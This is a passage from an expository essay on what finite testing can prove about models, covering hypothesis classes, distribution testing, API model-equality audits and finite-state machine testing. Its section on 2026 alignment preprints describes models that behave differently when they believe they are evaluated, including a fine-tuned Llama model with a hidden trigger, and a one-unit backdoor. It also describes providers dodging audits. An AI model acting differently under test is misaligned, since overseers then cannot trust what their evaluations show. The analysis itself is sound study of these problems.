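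The single-exception class has a VC dimension of 1. On any one input, some functions in the class are right and one is wrong, so the class produces both outputs. On two inputs, the class can't produce all four output patterns, because no function is wrong on both.

| Hypothesis class | Functions in the class | VC dimension | Smallest certifying set | Tests for n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 2^(2^n) | 2^n | 2^n | 1.1 trillion |
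| Thresholds | 2^n + 1 | 1 | at most 2 | 2 |
| Linear functions over bits | 2^n | n | n | 40 |
| f and all single-exception models | 2^n + 1 | 1 | 2^n | 1.1 trillion |

The thresholds and the single-exception class have the same number of functions and the same VC dimension, but the thresholds need two tests and the single-exception class needs 1.1 trillion.

Learning a member of the single-exception class is easy. Suppose a learner sees the model's outputs on 300 random inputs and predicts that the model computes f unless an exception has turned up. This prediction can be wrong only at the exception, so its error rate exceeds 1% only if the exception accounts for more than 1% of inputs and was absent from all 300 examples, which has a probability below 5%. The learner can therefore predict the model's outputs with 99% accuracy and 95% confidence, for any distribution of inputs. This does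 not certify the model on every input, because the exception may be an input that almost never comes up.

Goldman and Kearns found that removing f from this class lowers the teaching dimension from 2^n to 1, because showing the learner the exception at x identifies g_x. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) describes the same contrast in an equivalent class, where teaching the function that always outputs 0 requires every example and teaching any other function requires only one. A tester therefore has to check every input to prove a model correct, even though one well-chosen test can prove that a model is faulty.

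Every class with VC dimension 1 contains a function that is easy to certify, because a single example distinguishes it from all the others in the class. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) attributes the proof to Kuhlmann (1999). No one has yet proved or disproved a comparable guarantee for larger VC dimensions. Even if one holds, it would not help a tester much, because the functions that are easy to certify may be the faulty ones, as they are here.

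### How much a million passes should raise confidence

Even if tests cannot prove that a model is correct everywhere, they might make it much more probable. Suppose the tester starts with a probability of one half that the model computes f, and spreads the other half evenly over the 2^n single-exception models. A model that computes f passes any m distinct tests with certainty. A single-exception model passes them with probability 1 − m/2^n, since its exception is equally likely to be anywhere. After m passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is correct everywhere as

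(1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2)(1 − m/2^n)] = 1/(2 − m/2^n)

With n = 40 and a million tests, m/2^n is about 0.0000009 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5000002. To reach 95%, the tester would have to try about 95% of all inputs, which would cost more than $10 billion at a cent per test.

The starting probability makes little difference to this. Passing the tests multiplies the odds in favour of f by 1/(1 − m/2^n), whatever the starting odds, so a tester who was 99% sure beforehand is still 99% sure afterwards.

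The conclusion depends heavily on which faults the tester considers possible, as it did for Worden's table of products. Another tester might also start with a probability of 0.5 that the model is correct everywhere, but spread the other 0.5 evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100%, with failures on random inputs. A model with failure rate p passes m random tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which averages 1/(m + 1) over all values of p. For this tester, a million passes raise the probability that the model is correct everywhere from 0.5 to 0.999999.

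Both testers have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same results. They disagree about what faults the model could have had, and the passes don't show that the more confident tester is right. If the model has a fault, it is probably one that rarely causes failures, because a model with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once in a million tests.

### Indistinguishable models

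Two preprints from 2026 apply arguments of this kind to AI alignment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* contains Santos-Grueiro's theorem about models that may behave differently under test. The limit it describes holds however many times the same protocol is repeated and however much computing power is added, because the results do not contain the missing information.

The theorem assumes that there are two hypotheses about the model that agree on every conversation history in the protocol and differ elsewhere. This is very close to its conclusion, that nobody can tell the two apart from the results. The theorem does not show that the hypothesis class for a real model contains such a pair, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that a severely restricted class, such as models with no memory, might not contain one.

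He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the two versions failed at almost identical rates, 0.009% and 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48%. Tests without guardrails would easily reveal the problem, because the second agent fails on almost every such layout. The example therefore shows the danger of testing only one kind of input, but the single-exception argument is needed to show that the problem can persist whatever inputs the tester chooses.

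Santos-Grueiro also considers the objection that training favours simple models, which would not have hidden conditions. To answer it, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples to output a label for "refuse" when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated and a label for "comply" when they stated that it was deployed. The model chose the right label every time on new prompts. But when he reworded the deployment instructions, it produced the "comply" label only once in 1,440 attempts. A tester who had to guess the wording would probably have missed the behaviour that the original wording always triggered. However, two-thirds of the outputs contained neither label, which was a sign that something was wrong.

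The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can install a hidden condition when the training examples require one. It provides no evidence that a model would acquire such a condition without those examples. Santos-Grueiro therefore goes beyond his results when he concludes that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem in practice.

### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a procedure for certifying AI systems can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system over the full range of inputs, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The argument combines two theorems of different strength, one about computation and one about sampling.

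The computational theorem applies even to a verifier who can read all the weights. Checking that a property holds on every input is NP-hard for feedforward networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability result does not cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. The hardness result does apply, but it describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may be easy to verify. Existing solvers give exact answers for networks of moderate size.

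The sampling theorem assumes that for any finite set of queries, two systems exist that answer every query identically but have different alignment scores. A tractable verifier can make only finitely many queries, so it must give both systems in some such pair the same verdict. If one is aligned and the other is not, a sound verifier must reject both, and it is incomplete because it rejects the aligned one. As with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof also has a gap, because two systems with different scores may both be above the pass mark.

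A more serious problem is that Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the model itself, but the proof only allows it to query the model for outputs. A verifier that can read the weights might tell two models apart even if they give the same output for every query. The theorem therefore applies to black-box tests, not to every possible procedure.

Agarwal's main example shows how much the hypothesis class affects what tests can establish. Each model in the class takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the model's threshold. A model is aligned if its threshold is at most a cutoff of 0.05. The tester knows the cutoff, and querying 0.05 gives the right verdict on every model in the class except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal points out that models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers to any set of queries outside the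 interval between those values, but 0.05 is inside it. Agarwal also derives a minimum number of aligned models that any sound tester must reject after n queries. However, the derivation places the cutoff in a gap between the queries after the tester has chosen them, which is impossible if the specification is fixed before testing.

The paper's experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval bound propagation, a fast method, uses the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum output over a whole region. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but not the whole square. The method certified infinitely many inputs without querying any of them individually, which no black-box tester could do, although Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the sampling theorem. It probably failed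 on the full square because its bounds were loose or because the network made real errors, as it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. An exact check is also feasible, because the 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each piece, so its minimum on each piece is at a corner.

The sampling claim becomes correct if we assume that the specification tolerates no exceptions, the tester sees only outputs, and the hypothesis class includes the single-exception models. Under those assumptions, no sound tester can certify a correct model without trying every input. Agarwal is also right that the two obstacles are independent. A fast algorithm for every NP-hard problem would not reveal the output on an untested input, and a complete table of outputs could still take too long to check. Better algorithms or simpler networks can ease the computational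 obstacle, but overcoming the sampling obstacle requires access to the model's internals or a smaller hypothesis class.

Another 2026 preprint, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concerns provability instead. It shows that if a record of a model's behaviour is sufficiently complex, a fixed formal system cannot prove both that the record complies with a policy and that it is complex. Hasan concludes that some compliant behaviour is impossible to certify, but this does not follow, because compliance may be provable even when complexity is not. For example, if a policy permits everything, it is trivial to prove that any record complies.

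### The objection that real models are not arbitrary functions

Tests are not enough on their own to justify confidence in a model's behaviour on untested inputs. That confidence also depends on an assumption about the process that produced the model. One reasonable response to the single-exception argument is that nobody expects a real model to be perfect on a trillion inputs and wrong on one, because trained networks have regularities. People assume such regularities whenever they generalise from a test.

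The right assumption can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose the shop's assistant decides on refunds using 20 yes-or-no features of a conversation, and should grant one exactly when the order is late, the parcel is unopened and the customer paid by card. If the tester can assume that the assistant follows some rule of this form, a list of features that must each be present or absent, then five tests are enough, by a theorem of Goldman and Kearns. Two of the tests meet all three conditions and have opposite values for the other 17 features. If the assistant grants both refunds, none of those 17 features matters. The other three tests each break a different condition and meet the other two. If the assistant refuses all three refunds, all three conditions matter. But if the assistant might follow the right rule with a single exception, the tester needs to try all 1,048,576 combinations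 of feature values.

An assumption helps here only if it excludes single exceptions, and some plausible assumptions do not. A preference for short programs has little effect, because adding one line that names a 40-bit input to a program for f is enough to create an exception. A limit on the size of the network helps little more, because one extra ReLU unit is enough. The unit has a weight of +1 for each bit that is 1 in the chosen input, a weight of −1 for each bit that is 0, and a bias of 1 − k, where k is the number of 1s in that input. It outputs 1 on the chosen input and 0 on every other, so a connection from it to the output can reverse the answer on that input alone. To rule out such a unit, a tester needs a reason to think that training did not produce it, or a way to look for it in the weights.

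### The objection that one failing input may not matter

A single failure in a trillion inputs may not matter in practice. If all 2^40 inputs were equally common and users sent a billion queries a day, they would encounter the failure about once every three years, which is acceptable for a wrongly refused refund. But the shop then requires only a low failure rate on a stated distribution, which it can check by random sampling.

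The reply fails when someone is searching for the failing input. An attacker who can only send queries is in the same position as the tester, and would need about 550 billion attempts on average to find a single exception in a random place. But whoever planted the exception already knows where it is, and someone with a copy of the weights may be able to work it out. In the network with the extra unit, the signs of that unit's weights give the bits of the failing input. Once someone finds and publishes that input, anyone can use it, and its rarity in ordinary use no longer protects the shop.

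## Testing whether outputs follow a required distribution

Some specifications, like the one for the prize draw, concern how often each response appears, so checking responses one at a time cannot test them. The shop might have three such specifications. It tries out a new survey of 100 yes-or-no questions on model-simulated customers, and wants the completed surveys to be distributed like those of its real customers. It asks the assistant to make up six-digit discount codes, and wants all million codes to be equally likely so that they are hard to guess. It also pays a hosting company to run an open model, and wants the responses to have the same distribution as those of the published copy.

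### Counting repeats

Total variation distance is the usual measure of the gap between the model's output distribution P and the required distribution Q. It is half the sum of |P(s) − Q(s)| over all outputs s, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs. If the distance is 0.1, the probability that an output has a given property differs by at most ten percentage points between P and Q, and for some property it differs by exactly that much.

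An identity test uses samples from the model's output distribution P to decide whether P equals the required distribution Q or is at least ε away from it. Estimating all of P to within ε takes on the order of N/ε² samples when there are N possible outputs. Identity testing needs fewer samples because it only has to distinguish between those two cases.

The simplest test counts repeats. Suppose the assistant uses only half of the million discount codes, each equally often, and the half it uses has no obvious pattern. The distance between its output distribution and the uniform distribution is 0.5. A list of 10,000 outputs contains about 50 million pairs. If all the codes were equally likely, about 50 pairs would match, give or take 7. With half the codes missing, about 100 pairs match, give or take 10. The tester can therefore tell the two cases apart after seeing at most 1% of the codes.

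Smaller distances take more samples to detect. At distance ε from uniform, two samples match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/N, compared with 1/N for the uniform distribution. A list of m samples has about m²/2 pairs, so a uniform source produces about m²/(2N) matches, with random variation of about the square root of that number. The extra matches from a non-uniform source exceed this variation once m is on the order of √N/ε². Paninski (2008), in *A Coincidence-Based Test for Uniformity Given Very Sparsely Sampled Discrete Data*, also proved that no test can do substantially better. With far fewer than √N samples, there are usually no repeats, and we can't tell from a list of distinct codes which half the assistant is using.

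*An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing* (Valiant and Valiant, 2014) shows that √N/ε² samples are enough, up to a constant factor, for any known Q. The number can be much smaller when Q is concentrated. If a few dozen outputs have nearly all the probability, the number of samples needed is close to that for a distribution over a few dozen outputs.

Exact equality is a strict standard for simulated customers, since no model would match a real population perfectly. Valiant and Valiant showed in earlier work that if the test must also accept every P within ε/3 of Q, the number of samples needed for a fixed ε grows in proportion to N/log N instead of √N. This is nearly as many samples as it takes to estimate the whole distribution.

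### A survey with 100 questions

The survey has 2^100 possible sets of answers. For simplicity, suppose real customers split evenly on every question and their answers to different questions are independent, so Q is uniform. Then √N is about 10^15, and with ε = 0.1 the tester needs on the order of 10^17 completed surveys, which would cost about a quadrillion dollars at a cent each.

If the tester can assume that the model answers each question independently of the others, *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2017) gives a bound of √n/ε² for n yes-or-no questions, again omitting constants. For the survey, this is about 1,000.

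A model that favours one answer to every question by 51.25% to 48.75% shows how 1,000 surveys can be enough. Its distance from uniform is about 0.1. In 1,000 surveys, chance moves each percentage by about 1.6 points, so the tester can't detect a shift of 1.25 points from any single question. But the tester can divide each question's deviation by its expected chance variation, square the result and add up the results for all 100 questions. A uniform model scores about 100, give or take 14, and the shifted model scores about 162.

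This test fails badly if answers to different questions are not independent. A model that answers question 1 at random and repeats that answer for question 2 is at distance 0.5 from uniform, but its answers to each question still split evenly. Checking for independence also requires many completed surveys.

Real opinions are not independent. For example, a customer who found delivery slow is more likely to want compensation. A Bayesian network represents these links with arrows from each answer to the answers it directly influences. In *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2017), Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a few influences per answer add little to the number of samples needed if the tester knows where the arrows go and no relevant combination of answers is too rare. If the tester knows only that P and Q have the same arrows, Daskalakis and Pan's bound on the number of samples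 grows with n instead of √n.

Ising models, which come from the physics of magnets, have links with no direction, each making two answers more or less likely to agree. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath (2018), in *Testing Ising Models*, use the fact that two different Ising models must differ in the average of some answer or in how often some linked pair agrees, so the tester can check these averages and agreement rates one by one. The table assumes k = 150 links, each with a strength of at most β = 0.5, and at most d = 3 direct influences per answer in the Bayesian networks. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

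| Assumption about the answers | Order of the number of surveys | For n = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^(n/2)/ε² | 10^17 |
| Ising model | k²β²/(4ε²)² | 3.5 million |
| Bayesian network, arrows unknown | 2^(0.75(d+1)) × n/ε² | 80,000 |
| Bayesian network, arrows known | 2^(d/2) × √n/ε² | 2,800 |
| Independence | √n/ε² | 1,000 |

A feasible number of tests is therefore enough if each answer depends directly on only a few others, even when the answers aren't fully independent.

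### Sampling after a chosen beginning

These numbers apply to a tester who sees only completed surveys. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and some APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) return the probability of each token. The tester can then multiply the probabilities of the 100 answers to get P(s), the probability of the whole survey s. If Q(s) can also be computed, the total variation distance is the average of max(0, 1 − Q(s)/P(s)) over surveys sampled from the model. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 surveys are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many questions there are. Because this method estimates the distance itself, it also avoids the large number of surveys otherwise needed to accept near matches.

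Most endpoints, meaning one provider's service for one model, do not offer this kind of access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. They did so only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which would be enough for most yes-or-no answers.

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can still choose how an output begins. In a chat, the tester supplies the conversation so far, so they can fill in answers to the first 36 questions and sample the answer to question 37 many times. Theorists call this conditional sampling. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions Using Conditional Samples* (Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty, 2018) studies tests of this type. A simplified version has three steps.

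1. Have the model complete a survey, and cut it off after a random number of answers.
2. Sample the next answer repeatedly from that point, and compare the share of "yes" answers with the share Q requires.
3. Repeat with other surveys and other cuts, and reject if any share is clearly wrong.

The test works because the distance between P and Q is at most the sum, over the n questions, of the average difference in the probability of the next answer. If the distance is at least ε, these differences average at least ε/n. If they are spread evenly over all beginnings, the tester needs only a few beginnings but about n²/ε² samples after each. If a few beginnings have large differences, the tester needs about n/ε beginnings but only a few samples after each. A tester who doesn't know which is true can try a range of combinations, using on the order of n²/ε² samples in total, ignoring logarithmic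 factors. For the survey, this is about a million single answers. The tester doesn't have to assume anything about how the answers depend on one another, but must assume that the model continues a supplied beginning just as it would continue its own.

### Checking which model an API serves

The hosting company could save money by changing the model it runs, either by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer bits) or by serving a smaller model. Any tests the shop ran on the published copy, however thorough, apply to the hosted service only if the two behave the same way.

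Free text has far more possible outputs than a survey. Meta's open model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible responses of 50 tokens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a sample of responses from an API with a sample from the reference model. A sample of feasible size may contain no exact repeats, so they counted the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If the two sources are the same model, responses from different sources should agree as often, on average, as responses from one source. The test statistic is the average agreement within the first sample, plus that within the second, minus twice the average agreement between the two samples.

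In simulations with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power varied widely across the quantized and watermarked versions of five models included in that median. The test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

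In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11 endpoints as different from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position for each prompt, so it misses correlations between positions. Suppose one model answers two questions with "yes, yes" or "no, no", each half the time, and another gives all four combinations equally often. Each answer is "yes" half the time in both models, so this test can't distinguish them with any number of samples. Gao and colleagues prove this limitation in an appendix, but argue that common alterations such as quantization and fine-tuning change the frequencies at individual positions. The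 test's efficiency therefore depends on an assumption about how providers alter models.

A dishonest provider can also make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise benchmark questions or mix responses from the advertised model with those from a substitute. If only a tenth of the responses come from the substitute, the distance from the advertised model's distribution is a tenth of what it would be under full substitution, and the number of samples needed rises roughly a hundredfold.

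*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends the API 100 ordinary user prompts, once each. The tester also samples 100 responses to each prompt from a local copy of the genuine model, then scores every response, including the API's, by how highly the genuine model ranked each of its tokens. If the API is serving the genuine model, its score should be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores, so its percentiles across all the prompts should be uniformly distributed.

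The new test had an average power of 0.39 for detecting a 4-bit version of the model Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.21 for Gao and colleagues' method. Power was averaged over all possible shares of responses from the substitute model, from none to all. Both tests used 100 API calls, fewer than half the number in the original simulations. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. The new test also misses any change that leaves the pooled percentiles uniform, which could happen if scores rose on half the prompts and fell on the other half.

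A test can detect a statistical difference that doesn't matter to users. One endpoint left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character and caused Gao and colleagues' test to flag the model every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Token probabilities make much cheaper tests possible. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from ten requests with those from ten earlier ones. In a trial on 290 altered versions of five small models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one with probability 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.5 for guessing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. In over four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, but none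 of the providers they contacted confirmed one. The method misses any change that doesn't affect the first token's probabilities, such as a setting that shortens long responses.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity without probabilities by using carefully chosen prompts. At a temperature of zero, a model is supposed to output the most likely token every time. For some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small numerical variations cause the output to alternate between them. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie. The tester finds five such prompts, takes 50 reference samples of each, and later checks each with three new samples. If an unchanged model outputs each of the two tokens with equal probability, the three samples for a given prompt agree a quarter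 of the time, but they agree on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

On altered versions of nine models, Chauvin and colleagues' method had a 0.9 probability of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one, compared with 0.61 for Gao and colleagues' test at a similar cost. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model. This method also uses only the first token of the output.

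These two methods are good at detecting that a model has changed, but they reveal little about what changed. They can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might make no difference to the shop's customers. A passed test is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models, and cautions that passing it does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the evaluated samples. A provider that altered the model's responses to a single untested prompt would pass every test described here.

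### Testing behaviour during one long interaction

All these tests start afresh for each sample. A tester cannot do that with only one continuing interaction, such as bidding against another trading program, where each action may depend on everything that came before. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes agents that keep a list of possible behaviours for the other party and update the probability of each as they observe its actions. This shows which behaviour on the list best fits the observed actions, but the other party may not actually be following any behaviour on the list.

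In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) directly test a single hypothesised behaviour, which gives a probability for each possible next action given the history so far. At every step, the tester records the real action and samples another from the hypothesis, using the same real history. A score function then measures how well the real and simulated sequences each fit the hypothesis. For example, it can divide the probability of each action by that of the most likely action at that step, then average the results. The test statistic compares the two sequences' scores.

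The tester also needs to know how much the statistic varies when the hypothesis is true. Standard formulas for independent, identically distributed data don't apply, so the algorithm samples 50 sequences from the hypothesis, computes the statistic for each, and fits a skewed bell curve to the values. It updates the fit as the interaction continues, and rejects the hypothesis if the statistic's observed value is too unlikely under that curve.

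In simulations of 10,000 steps, the algorithm was nearly always right about agents that followed fixed sequences of random probabilities, with up to 20 possible actions. It failed when it used only the score function that compares each action's overall frequency with its average predicted frequency, because both became uniform over time for every agent. Like the statistic that counts matching tokens, this function discarded the information that distinguished the behaviours. Adding either of the other two score functions corrected the problem, though one of them needed far more data when there were many actions.

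The algorithm was less accurate with agents that adapted to the other player. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some agents followed decision trees whose branches depended on the other player's past actions, and many of those branches were never reached during play. If a hypothesis was wrong only in those branches, the algorithm had no data that could reveal the error. Accuracy improved considerably when the other player acted at random, especially for the decision-tree agents. It remained fairly low for neural network agents, partly because some pairs of networks had almost identical action probabilities and distinguishing them would have taken far more data.

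## How limits on a model's structure reduce the tests needed

In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, some wrong hypotheses about an agent survived because they were wrong only in branches of its decision tree that play never reached. A tester who can restart the interaction can try to reach every branch, but there may be infinitely many unless the agent's structure is limited. Four such limits have a known effect on the number of tests. They concern how much a system remembers, how many features of an input can combine to cause a failure, how large the system is, and how its parts connect.

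### Bounded memory

The standard model of a device with limited memory is the finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input makes it produce an output and move to a next state, which may be the same one. The output and next state depend only on the current state and the input, so the current state is the machine's only memory of its past.

Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, asked what an experimenter could learn about a finite-state machine from its inputs and outputs alone. He proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if there is no known limit on its number of states, because some other machine would give the same results and behave differently later. But if two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis explain in *Black Box Checking*, they will differ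 on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. An experimenter who knows this limit can therefore identify the machine by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, resetting the machine before each one. For five states and ten possible inputs, that is a billion sequences.

A tester who has a specification needs far fewer tests, because they only have to check whether the machine matches it. M. P. Vasilevskii published the standard method in 1973, and Chow published it in *Testing Software Design* (1978). The method assumes that the specification is itself a finite-state machine in which no two states behave identically. The tester must also know that the implementation always responds the same way to the same input sequence, that a reset returns it to its starting state, and that its number of states is within some limit.

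Suppose the shop's assistant handles refunds in conversations made up of just two messages, "refund" and "confirm". The specification has two states.

| State | Customer sends "refund" | Customer sends "confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (start) | Asks "Are you sure?" and moves to Waiting | Replies "Nothing to confirm" and stays Idle |
| Waiting | Asks "Are you sure?" and stays Waiting | Pays the refund and moves to Idle |

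If the assistant has at most two states, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. Find a way to reach each state. The assistant starts in Idle, and "refund" takes it to Waiting.
2. Find a message that tells the states apart. Here "confirm" does so, because only Waiting responds to it with a payment.
3. From each state, send each message, then send "confirm" to check which state the assistant has moved to. Reset before each new sequence.

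With R for "refund" and C for "confirm", this gives RC, CC, RRC and RCC. The tester can drop RC because RCC begins with it, which leaves three tests and eight messages. If the assistant passes them, it has responded differently to "confirm" before and after the first R, so it must have been in two different states. It has no other states, and the tests have checked all four entries in the table. Of the 1,296 two-state machines that use these two messages and three responses, the three tests rule out every one that behaves wrongly.

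Now suppose the assistant has one extra state. It could use that state to record that the customer has asked twice, and pay on the third request without waiting for confirmation. It would pass all three tests, since none contains three requests in a row. To allow for the extra state, the tester inserts each possible message before the final C of each test. This gives six tests, and one of them, RRRC, exposes the fault.

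With k extra states, the tester has to insert every possible sequence of k messages, which takes 3 × 2^k tests. That is 3,072 tests for 10 extra states, 3.1 million for 20 and 3.3 trillion for 40. Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, gives the general rule that k extra states multiply the test's length by d^k, where d is the number of possible inputs. A lower bound of the same form shows that no choice of tests avoids this growth.

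If the limit is set too low, passing the tests no longer guarantees correct behaviour. A tester who allows for nine extra states has no guarantee about an assistant with ten, even if it passes all 1,536 tests. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) describes assumptions like this limit as expressing the gap between passing a finite set of tests and conforming to the specification.

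### Checking one rule on an unknown machine

The shop may have only a rule for its assistant, such as "never pay without a confirmation", rather than a complete design. Peled and colleagues use the term "black-box checking" for testing a rule on a machine of unknown structure. Their procedure combines learning with testing.

1. A learning algorithm by Dana Angluin builds a small machine that fits all the responses so far.
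2. A program called a model checker searches this conjectured machine for a sequence that breaks the rule.
3. If the search finds one, the tester tries that sequence on the real system. Either the real system also breaks the rule, or its response shows that the conjecture was wrong and learning resumes.
4. If the search finds none, the tester uses the Vasilevskii–Chow method to compare the conjecture with the real system, allowing for one more state at a time up to the limit. Any difference goes back to the learning algorithm.

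The worst case for this procedure is a combination lock, a machine with n states in a row. In each state, one input leads to the next state and every other input leads back to the start. With p possible inputs there are p^(n−1) combinations, or ten billion for a lock with 11 states and ten digits. A tester must try all of them, because the lock gives the same responses as a machine with no fault until someone enters the combination. But anyone who knows the combination can demonstrate the fault in a number of steps proportional to n + p.

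Peled and colleagues regard such locks as pathological. In a typical machine whose transitions and outputs are random, short sequences of inputs reach every reachable state and tell any two states apart. If such a machine has a fault, a tester will almost always find it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. If it has none, proving this still takes a number of tests exponential in the difference between the limit on the number of states and the actual number. A tester who runs out of time still learns that either the system keeps the rule, or the system and its smallest violation both exceed a size that depends on the time spent.

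Starting a new conversation resets a language model, and setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness. A useful limit on the number of states is much harder to justify. Peleska (2008) observes that hardware always imposes some limit, but one far too large for practical tests of equivalence. A controller with one kilobyte of memory can have 2^8192 states. The number of inputs is also a problem, because if every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 counts as an input, allowing for two extra states multiplies the number of tests by 2.5 billion.

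Peled and colleagues suggest counting only the states that matter to the rule. A shop assistant might need to remember only whether the customer has confirmed, even if it tracks much else. That could reduce the number of states to two or three, but the limit would then be a claim about how the model works, and no fact about its hardware can support that claim.

### Few interacting features

The shop's 20 yes-or-no features gave about a million kinds of conversation, and with no assumption connecting one kind to another, the tester needed 310 million tests. Suppose instead that every fault depends on at most two features. For example, the assistant might mishandle a late order whenever the customer is a minor, whatever the other 18 features are. The tester then needs only a covering array of strength two, which is a list of conversations in which every pair of features takes all four combinations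 of values. The 190 pairs of features have 760 combinations in total, and eight tests can cover them all.

The list is easy to construct. In the first test, all 20 features are "no". For the other seven tests, choose four in which a given feature is "yes", and make a different choice for each feature. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so this works for up to 35 features. To see why, take any two of them:

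- Both are "no" in the first test.
- Two sets of four tests out of seven must overlap, so both are "yes" in at least one test.
- The two sets differ but have the same size, so each contains a test that the other lacks. Each feature is therefore "yes" somewhere while the other is "no".

Seven tests can cover every pair among at most 15 features, so the minimum for 20 features is eight. The number then rises very slowly, and the same construction covers every pair among 1,000 features with 14 tests.

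If a language model fails only some of the time, each kind of conversation must be tested repeatedly. Suppose a fault makes the assistant fail in at least 1% of conversations with a certain pair of values. Then 300 conversations of each of the eight kinds, or 2,400 tests instead of 310 million, will reveal the fault with 95% confidence.

If faults can depend on up to t features, the tester needs an array of strength t. Choosing tests at random gives an upper bound on its length. Each random test has a 1 in 2^t chance of containing a particular setting of t features. For t = 6, there are about 2.5 million settings to cover, and 935 random tests leave fewer than one of them uncovered on average, so some list of 935 tests must cover them all. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of interacting features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

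The evidence for small values of t comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) collected failure reports from several kinds of system and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. The table gives the cumulative share of failures by number of conditions.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
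|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these reports needed more than six conditions, but the reports cover only failures that someone encountered and diagnosed. A fault that needed 20 particular conditions would hardly ever occur by accident, so its absence from the reports is weak evidence that no such fault exists. The reports are therefore a good guide to the failures ordinary users will encounter, but not to those an attacker might look for.

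Conventional programs can also be expected to behave this way because people write branches one condition at a time, and few programmers write a branch with ten conditions. A neural network's architecture doesn't limit how many inputs can interact. Each unit adds up weighted signals from thousands of others, and the single extra unit that can create an exception on a 40-bit input responds to all 40 bits at once.

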